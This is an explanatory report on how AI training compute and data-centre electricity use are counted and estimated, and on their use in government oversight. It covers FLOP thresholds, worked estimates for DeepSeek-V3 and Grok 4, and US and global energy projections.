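# The compute and electricity use of AI as indicators, limits and levers for governance

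## Why would a government watch the compute and electricity that AI uses?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build and run their systems on specialised computer chips that use large amounts of electricity. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the chips and the calculations they perform. Compute first became a policy matter through trade and security. The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it asked developers to report very large computing jobs. Electricity became a policy matter through concerns about household bills and strained power grids. Officials are interested in both because chips and power lines are physical objects that can be counted, whereas much of what an AI company does consists of code, data and know-how, which outsiders cannot see and which anyone who obtains them can copy.

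### Chips, operations and megawatt-hours

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many multiplications and additions at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so operators connect thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single machine. They house the cluster in a data centre, a building with a large power supply and its own cooling. One data centre may serve several customers.

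To train a model, a developer runs a vast body of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs are good. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single use takes little compute, but millions of uses may together take more than training did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites company estimates from around 2021 that put inference at 60 per cent of Google's machine-learning energy use and 90 per cent of Amazon's AI workload. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) still cites estimates of up to 80 or 90 per cent for AI computing as a whole. A government that tracks total AI compute is therefore mostly measuring inference, with some training mixed in.

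A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computing work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine does it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds in both units. Developers had to notify the government of training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real workloads achieve only part of a chip's peak speed, and at 40 per cent of peak the same run would take about 29 days.

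Electricity has a matching pair of units. A megawatt (MW) is a rate, like the flow from a tap, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is an amount, like the water in the bath. A Harvard-led study of very large US data centres, which appeared in November 2026, gives a worked case. According to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*, the researchers had no official readings, so they multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of how hard the site runs. The average capacity was 39.9 MW. Flat out for 8,760 hours, such a site would use about 350,000 MWh. The study's total, 82 million MWh across 403 sites, comes to about 203,000 MWh each, or 58 per cent of that maximum. (The headline writer put terawatts where terawatt-hours belong, which turns an amount into a rate. It is an easy slip.)

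A chip's specifications link compute to electricity use. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in training, so a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s needs about 100,000 of them. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, the cluster would draw about 128 MW, not counting networking, storage and cooling, and use about 89,000 MWh over the 29-day run. Each step rests on an assumption, and newer chips do more calculation per megawatt-hour, so the conversion needs redoing for every generation of hardware.

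### An indicator, a constraint and a lever

Governments can have three quite different things in mind when they talk about AI's compute or electricity.

One reason is that compute can serve as an *indicator* of what AI can do. Developers have fairly reliably obtained more capable models by using more compute for training. Researchers have fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that predict how a model's average error falls as compute rises. These curves are much less dependable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls compute a "rough proxy" for capability.

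Compute and electricity are also a *constraint*, because a shortage of either prevents some AI work from happening. Tanner and colleagues report that a developer can design and build a data centre in two to three years, while a large new grid connection in the established European and North American hubs takes seven to ten years on average. Nobody designed this wait as AI policy, and it slows developers regardless of how careful they are.

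A *lever* is something a government can require or withhold. For example, a government can require a report once a training run passes a set number of operations (a compute threshold), keep chips from a foreign buyer, or refuse a building permit. Sastry and colleagues divide such measures into visibility (knowing who develops what), allocation (steering who gets compute) and enforcement (stopping those who break the rules).

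The same quantity can work well in one role and badly in another. Using it in one role can also make it less useful in another. If a legal duty begins at a fixed number of operations, for example, developers have a reason to stay just under that number or to count operations in a way that favours them, so the count becomes a worse indicator than it was before the duty existed.

### The case for compute

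Sastry and colleagues, whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Cambridge, give the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. They begin by contrasting AI with most industries, where regulators police the sale and use of products. A trained model is a file that its owner may release or a thief may steal, and a single copy then runs on a small number of chips that nobody is likely to find. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a government that wants to step in before a dangerous model exists can do so during training, when the project is largest and hardest to hide.

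They then name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

Large clusters are detectable because they sit in industrial buildings the size of several football fields, with cooling plant, power lines and permit records. The paper, from early 2024, described clusters that drew dozens of megawatts. Developers now plan many campuses in the hundreds or thousands of megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware, so the biggest sites have become easier to detect. The paper acknowledges that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that training spread over many sites would be harder to detect.

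Chips are **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds one can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by unplugging it. Capacity that one customer is using is also unavailable to another. Ideas, by contrast, can be used by many people at once and are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up the speed, memory and communication bandwidth of each chip model. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

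**A concentrated supply chain.** At the time of the paper, Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. A rule that binds a few firms could therefore affect most of the world's supply. These market shares are now historical, and the authors warned that the shares could change.

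In their comparison compute alone among the inputs rates "high" on all four. They rate a trained model low on both detectability and quantifiability.

The argument that compute is easy to measure is strong for hardware but weaker for what the hardware does. Sastry and colleagues write that compute can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which is fair for chips. But they admit in a note that measures of the operations that went into a particular model are not yet fully standardised. CSET finds no generally accepted standard for compute accounting, in some cases not even between divisions of one company. A threshold in FLOP depends on this count of operations. Sastry and colleagues also say that finding an AI data centre is not enough to identify the models inside it. Somebody with access to the machines has to report how they are used, which raises questions of privacy and commercial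 secrecy.

They also warn that better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, that some small specialised models may be dangerous, and that control over compute could concentrate power in a few governments and companies. In response, they propose confining controls to industrial-scale computing and revisiting the limits periodically. That seems sensible, though other kinds of regulation would have to cover small dangerous models.

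### How far electricity resembles compute

Electricity is, in principle, even easier to quantify than compute, because utilities meter it for billing and a megawatt-hour is the same unit everywhere. Electricity use on the scale of an AI campus is also fairly easy to detect, because it requires substations and high-voltage lines or a dedicated power plant.

But a meter reading belongs to the utility and its customer, and a government does not automatically see it. Aldern, in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, notes that US surveys of electricity sales usually sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, so they do not count data centres separately. He reports that Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centres bought 28 per cent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. Harvard-led researchers, using capacity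 estimates for 142 sites, put the data centres' share of all electricity sales in the state at about 15 per cent. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they are shares of different totals and the study left out smaller sites. But an official who had only the study would have a poor idea of how much of Dominion's electricity goes to data centres.

Electricity differs from chips on the supply side because no single company plays the role that ASML does. Many companies generate electricity from many fuels, and a data-centre owner can join them by building a plant on site whose output never passes through the utility's meter. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites the firm Cleanview's count of at least 46 data centres, with 56 gigawatts of capacity, that do this. The Institute is an advocacy group and got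 the figures third-hand. The capacity is also more than three times that of all 403 sites in the Harvard-led study, so it presumably includes much that has not been built yet. Even if the true total is far lower, a government that relied on grid data would miss a large amount of capacity.

Electricity has many uses besides AI. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Tanner and colleagues, and AI accounted for only part of that. A government can withhold power or permits from data centres. The Netherlands stopped granting permits for new hyperscale data centres for nine months, and Ireland's energy regulator set strict conditions for grid connections. These measures can limit the total amount of computing in a place, but they are a clumsy way to influence which models anyone trains there, because they affect a bank's servers as much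 as an AI developer's.

### Two groups of officials who want different records

Energy and environmental regulators want to know how much power a facility uses, where and when, and how that affects bills, emissions and water. They need *facility-level* information, which describes a building or campus. AI safety regulators want to know what a developer is training, with how much compute and under what precautions. For this they need *model-level* information, which describes one AI system wherever its developer trained it. Facilities and models do not correspond one to one, because one data centre may serve dozens of customers, and one model may pass through several data centres between its first training run and its daily use.

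The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, is an example of a body that monitors data centres for their energy use. Its head, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters that they are a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into" (*US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by*). The agency began pilot surveys in March 2026 that cover energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*. Those topics do not include AI models or their training, and a grid planner would have little use for that information.

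In November the agency proposed a national annual survey of data centres with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 respondents, would collect figures for the previous year, and would publish them only in aggregate. This would be a real improvement on estimates for national energy statistics, but the published results would be of almost no use to a safety regulator. Frontier training runs last weeks or months, so a developer could start one, finish it and release the model before the site's owner had filled in the form. Even a monthly figure for a single site would not show whether its chips were used for training. A figure of 89,000 MWh, for example, would fit the 10²⁶-operation run worked out above and a month of answering customers' questions on the same chips equally well.

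Efficiency ratios help even less. European rules require operators of larger data centres to report power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy that its IT equipment uses. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) cites an EU average of 1.36, and 1.21 for sites above 10 MW. If a site with a PUE of 1.36 whose equipment uses 100 MWh were replaced by one with a PUE of 1.21 whose equipment uses 1,000 MWh, the ratio would improve, but total electricity use would rise from 136 MWh to 1,210 MWh, almost nine times as much. Onitiu and colleagues object to this on environmental grounds. A safety regulator could object more simply that the ratio would be the same whatever the chips were computing.

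Model-level records, in turn, lack much of what energy officials need. A developer's report that training took 10²⁶ operations doesn't show which substation carried the load, at what hours, or how much cooling it required, and it leaves out all the inference that follows. Energy figures for a model only partly fill these gaps. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists what a provider would have to state alongside such a figure, including which equipment and buildings it covers, the PUE, and the share of idle reserve capacity. Even a careful per-query figure can mislead about total electricity use. Google reported that it cut the energy of a median Gemini prompt by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, but Tanner and colleagues note that its data centres' electricity use grew by 27 per cent in 2024.

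Some rules connect the oversight of AI compute with the oversight of facilities and energy use. Executive Order 14110 called for reporting the location and total computing power of large clusters, which is facility-level data, for safety purposes. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document both training compute and known or estimated energy consumption. However, *VERA* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI systems against the Act, cautions that an organisation that only runs someone else's model may be unable to observe either. The standards body IEEE is working on a method, P7100, that would separate AI computing from other computing in energy accounts.

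Governments lack a record of which customer used which chips for which model. Companies already hold much of this information. Cloud providers know whom they bill for what, and CSET reports that many large companies log compute by project. Sastry and colleagues explore the option of requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identity and report very large jobs to a regulator, though they do not all agree that this is desirable. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report its jobs, so the regulator has to rely on the developer's own count.

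## How is the compute behind an AI model counted?

A model's training compute is nearly always calculated, because profilers, which are programs that try to log operations during a run, tend to overcount or undercount. Developers calculate it from their own records, and outsiders from whatever the developer has published. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of more than 3,700 AI models, explains the two usual methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One counts the arithmetic that a model of a given size needs to process its training data. The other multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran.

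### Counting operations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are mostly its weights. For each training token there is a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights so that the prediction improves. The standard approximation for the whole run is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

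The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, for two operations. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It uses the result for the inputs to correct the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four. If the developer runs the same data through the model twice, the token count doubles.

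The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text. The omitted part grows with the length of the text, but the error is small for a large conventional model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 2,448 billion operations per token, and the formula gives 2,430 billion.

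For mixture-of-experts models, only the active parameters belong in the formula, because these models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token (DeepSeek, 2024). Using the larger number would overstate the compute 18-fold. It would also raise the estimate from well below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, to about six times that level.

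Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. Chip makers and Epoch AI count that as two FLOP, but some papers count it as one, which halves the total.

### Counting hardware time

The other formula needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format, since a chip performs more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits. Utilisation is harder to determine. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. When DeepSeek trained V3, each training step took 19.9 seconds, and chips were idle for about two of those seconds because their part of the work had not arrived. DeepSeek also reserved up to 20 of each chip's processing units for communication.

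Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical hardware utilisation for large training runs. Some published figures fall outside that range, including 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

For some models, the developer has published only the chip time. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took roughly 2,500 days of work on a single Nvidia V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. Epoch AI estimated from this that training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming that the chips used a 16-bit number format, for which the V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and that they ran at 30 per cent of that peak on average. Both assumptions are reasonable but could be wrong, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

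### DeepSeek-V3, counted both ways

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to apply both methods to the same run. The company reports 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Counting operations gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The chips were H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia built to comply with US export rules. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's peak as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the same as the H100's. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the first total by this figure gives a utilisation of about 35 per cent.

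That number is plausible, but this is a weak check, because only a gross error in the inputs would have produced an implausible one. Zhao and colleagues, engineers at DeepSeek, later provided a stronger check when they measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the technical report.

They also give utilisation as 38.9 or 43.7 per cent, not 35, because they count operations differently. The simple formula gives 222 billion operations per token. The 38.9 per cent figure corresponds to 250 billion, because it includes the attention arithmetic that the formula omits. The 43.7 per cent figure corresponds to about 280 billion, because it counts attention between every pair of tokens, including attention from a token to later text, which the model does not need. The same run therefore comes to 3.3,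 3.7 or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a spread of a quarter, even though the developer has disclosed everything needed for the calculation.

The number format matters more. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 per cent of that higher peak would have estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three quarters more than the simple formula gives.

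All of these inputs come from DeepSeek. The check shows that the company's figures are consistent with each other. It would catch a careless misreport, but not a developer who understated the tokens and the chip-hours in the same proportion.

### From FLOP to chips, megawatts and gigawatt-hours

The hardware formula can also be reversed to find how many chips a run needs, which is a step towards estimating its electricity use from its compute. For example, a run might use 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. With the peak rounded to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run needs about 32,000 chips.

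Epoch AI estimates the power per chip by starting from the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts. It multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, a ratio taken from Nvidia's eight-chip machine, and by a power usage effectiveness of 1.08, based on Google's disclosures. The result is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so the run draws about 45 MW and uses 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or thousands of MWh).

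| Run, at 40% utilisation | Chips | Power | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, H100s, 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 97 GWh |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, H100s, 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 9.7 GWh |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, H100s, 180 days | 16,000 | 23 MW | 97 GWh |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, newer chip, 90 days | 13,000 | 26 MW | 56 GWh |

Doubling the length of the run halves the power it needs but leaves the total electricity it uses unchanged, so a developer who can wait longer can train the same model at a much smaller site. The last row assumes a chip with 2.5 times the H100's peak speed that draws 2 kilowatts, including its overheads. These are round figures for the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks.

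Newer sites don't always need less power for the same computing capacity, though. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. That is nearly 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, slightly more than the 1.4 used above, although the site's power capacity may exceed what its chips draw.

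The other inputs affect the estimate about as much as the choice of chip. At 30 per cent utilisation, the 10²⁶ run needs 43,000 H100s, 60 MW and 130 GWh. At 40 per cent utilisation, but with the average European efficiency ratio of 1.36 instead of Google's 1.08, it uses about 120 GWh.

Epoch AI has done this conversion for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours. It multiplies the chips' electricity use by 2.03 to include other hardware and by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion, and assumes that average draw is three quarters of the maximum. The total is 310 GWh, about three times the figure for the 10²⁶ run in the table.

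Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This does not fit well with the estimate of 246 million H100-hours, which at full speed would yield about 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together they imply a utilisation of 57 per cent, which is above the usual range. One would expect Grok 4 to fall below that range, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest largely on vague public statements from xAI, so either could be far off.

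### Compute that the formulas miss

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring program or another model rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The factor of 6 doesn't fit this process because producing a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, and the developer may discard many of the attempts. To estimate the compute, an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of them were used to update the weights.

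Chip-hours are no easier to convert to FLOP. Text generation depends more on the speed of a chip's memory than on the speed of its arithmetic, so utilisation falls. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know little about the actual figure. At 10 per cent, a given number of operations takes four times as many chip-hours as at 40 per cent. Applying a pre-training utilisation to all of a developer's chip time would therefore overstate the FLOP.

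This mattered little while the later stages of training were small. DeepSeek reports 5,000 chip-hours of post-training for V3, or 0.2 per cent of the total. But Epoch AI, in an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, estimates that the reinforcement learning for a related model, DeepSeek R1-Zero, used one fifth as much compute as pre-training. According to the essay, compute for reasoning training was then growing tenfold every three to five months. Growth at that pace cannot last long because a developer's total supply of chips is limited, but this stage could become the larger part of training before growth slows.

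Much training text now comes from other models, and methods differ on whether the compute used to generate it counts towards a model's training. Epoch AI's totals leave it out, while the EU's rules include it. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training, which the essay calls a relatively extreme case.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only the student's training leaves out the teacher's compute. For example, DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason, but its table of V3's training costs has no line for R1.

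It is not obvious how to count a teacher's compute toward its students. If a teacher that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP trains ten students, adding its full compute to each counts the same run ten times, for a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing the compute among the students would lower each one's count whenever the developer trained another. Counting the full amount seems right for measuring what it took to make a given student possible, but wrong for adding up how much computing a company or country has done. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student's developer may not know how much compute it took.

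The same problem arises when a developer builds on an existing model. Epoch AI includes the compute of the pre-trained base model in the new model's total and records the extra training, known as fine-tuning, in a separate column. But it does not count variants of the same base separately in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, because dozens of lightly modified copies of Llama would otherwise qualify.

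Discarded experiments are probably the largest omission from published compute figures, which normally cover only the final training run. CSET notes that developers usually leave out previous training runs, and DeepSeek says its total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

Denain and Wu estimated how much this leaves out. They used figures from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP behind the models each company released in a matching period, converted it into dollars using assumed utilisation rates and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and compared the result with the disclosed spending. By this method, final runs made up 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI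 in 2024 put the share at 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion.

These shares are uncertain. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total comes from a single video model, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The shares are also shares of spending, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual operations. Still, three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their research compute on work other than the runs that produced their released models.

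The compute used for the final training run can fall from one model to the next while the total used for development rises. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because the company had shifted its attention to post-training. It also thinks that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

### How Epoch AI estimates what developers don't publish

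When a developer publishes neither the size of a model and its data nor the hardware behind it, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. Each curve gives a compute estimate for the model in question, and Epoch AI takes the median. To allow for better algorithms, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

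Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴. These estimates rely on the assumption that more compute leads to higher scores, so they cannot be used as evidence for it, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from analyses of that relationship.

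The database grades each entry by how far the true value may lie from the recorded one, in either direction, with 90 per cent confidence. The margin is a factor of 3 for a "confident" entry, 10 for a "likely" one and about 31 for a "speculative" one. For a recorded value of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the "confident" range is about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, so even with the best grade, the true value could be above or below 10²⁵. The "speculative" range is about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶.

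Some entries are more precise than their grade suggests. Epoch AI grades its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative, but gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ in its reasoning.

Estimating training compute from test scores fails for reasoning models, which score higher partly because they compute for longer when answering. Epoch AI does not use the method for them. Its list of 33 models that it believes exceed 10²⁵ FLOP includes eight with no compute figure, among them OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included these eight because of their performance and the chips their developers had. It could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed the threshold.

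Coverage of 2026 is even thinner. In late November 2026 that list contained no model released during the year. It therefore had no estimate for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although Epoch AI had tested both on real work tasks that month, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. The list is an imperfect guide, since it also omits Grok 4, for which Epoch AI does have an estimate, and much of its text seems to date from mid-2025. But in September 2026 Epoch AI's overview of its findings still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Some developer had probably completed a larger run by then. It is probably missing because developers who disclose little about compute have left Epoch AI without the inputs for either formula, and its fallback no longer works on the leading models.

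In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI also estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference combined. Such figures can give an upper bound on the compute used in a training run. A site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, running one training job and nothing else for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, four times the estimate for Grok 4.

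## How much electricity does AI use, and how does anyone know?

The method for converting chips to megawatt-hours (MWh) for one training run also works for a whole country, and the best-known national estimates use a version of it. There is no national meter for AI, so researchers estimate what all data centres use and then assign part of the total to AI. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million MWh) in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives world consumption as 28,200 TWh that year, so data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent. The IEA's figures imply that sites built for AI used about a third of the data-centre total.

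### Counting shipped servers

In the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity, and will use 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent, in 2030. They work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy supports, and their report updates one the laboratory published in 2024.

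They start with figures from market-research firms on how many servers manufacturers ship. From these they work out how many servers are running in a given year, assuming that servers with AI chips last five years on average. They multiply the number of each type by its average power and add storage and network equipment. Finally, they multiply by a PUE for each kind of data centre, to allow for cooling and power losses. The average power of a server comes from a simple formula:

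average power = (working power × busy share) + (idle power × idle share)

The laboratory calls the busy share "utilisation". By this measure, a chip that is training counts as almost fully busy even if it runs at only 40 per cent of its peak speed.

A server rated at 10 kilowatts might draw 8 when working and 2 when idle. The laboratory assumes that training servers are busy 80 per cent of the time, so this server would average 6.8 kilowatts if used for training. It assumes that inference servers will be busy only 20 per cent of the time in 2030, because operators need enough of them to meet peak demand, so the same server would average 3.2 kilowatts if used for inference.

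| Assumption | US data centres in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 TWh | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom AI chips shipped | 664 TWh | 12.1% |
| AI servers last four years, not five | 590 TWh | 10.7% |
| Inference servers busier, with higher idle power | 782 TWh | 14.2% |
| All low or all high values together | 521–843 TWh | 9.5–15.3% |

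The laboratory calculated the range in the last row by setting several uncertain assumptions to their lowest or highest values at once, so the range is not a statistical confidence interval. Every scenario assumes that current trends continue.

The assumptions about inference servers matter most, and there is little evidence for them. In its 2024 report, the laboratory assumed that these servers were busy 40 per cent of the time. It lowered the figure after industry experts said the true one was much lower, but it has no measurements to confirm this. Experts also suggested that idle AI servers may draw half their rated power, because operators keep them ready to answer quickly. A hardware architect at a chip maker supported 20 per cent, the figure Brookhaven National Laboratory had measured. At 50 per cent idle power, the inference server in the example would average 5.6 kilowatts instead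 of 3.2. The highest scenario assumes no more than 30 per cent, so if the experts are right, even its estimate of 15.3 per cent of US electricity could be too low.

Errors in the shipment figures are more likely to make the estimate too high than too low. Recent forecasts have cut the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 by as much as half, partly because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips. The laboratory also counts all the world's custom AI chips as if they were in the United States, although Google runs some of its own in Asia and Europe. The model appears to treat every shipped server as running, which would overstate consumption if chips sit in storage waiting for power. Chip orders cover only the next six months to two years, and the shipment figures beyond that are forecasts.

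Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) projected that data centres would use 6.7 to 12.0 per cent of US electricity in 2028. The update projects 9.5 to 15.3 per cent, but for 2030. Most of the increase comes from looking two years further ahead, because the update's figure for 2028 is 464 TWh, just above the middle of the earlier range of 325 to 580 TWh (Smith 2025, slides on the report).

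The percentages also depend on how much electricity everyone else uses. The 11.8 per cent figure is based on other US demand growing by 24 per cent between 2024 and 2030. If other demand grew by half as much, the same 649 TWh would be about 12.9 per cent.

The IEA also works from server shipments. It supplements them with satellite images of 93 large AI sites, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. In April 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be about 3 per cent of world electricity demand.

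This projection is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's. The laboratory's growth rates imply about 234 TWh for the United States in 2025, leaving about 250 TWh for the rest of the world. In 2030, the United States would use 649 TWh of the 1,000 TWh total, leaving about 350 TWh. For both projections to hold, US consumption would have to nearly triple while consumption elsewhere rose by only 40 per cent. More likely, the two forecasts assume different chip shipments. In 2025 the IEA projected only about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, and Smith and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of how sensitive such forecasts are to shipment assumptions.

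### Counting buildings

The Harvard-led study of 403 US sites started from buildings instead. *Nature Sustainability* published it on 16 November 2026, according to the news site The Vanguard USA. A June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), explains the method. Hyperscale data centres are the very large ones that the biggest cloud and internet companies run or rent.

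The researchers obtained a commercial list of 675 such sites and kept the 403 for which they could establish the building's floor area, checking them against maps and satellite images. The list gave a power capacity for 397 of these, and they estimated it for the other six from floor area, climate and grid region.

The researchers had no load factors for individual sites (a site's average draw as a share of its capacity), so they tried four values. A load factor of 0.48 gives 68 TWh for the 403 sites, 0.58 gives the central estimate of 82, 0.663 gives 93 and 0.70 gives 99. The published range of 68 to 99 TWh therefore reflects only uncertainty about load, not errors in the listed capacities or the exclusion of sites that the researchers dropped. The electricity figures are the same in the preprint and the published study, but the central estimate of carbon emissions fell from about 45 million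 to 25.7 million tonnes.

The central 82 TWh is well under half of the laboratory's 192 TWh for 2024, but the two totals cover different things.

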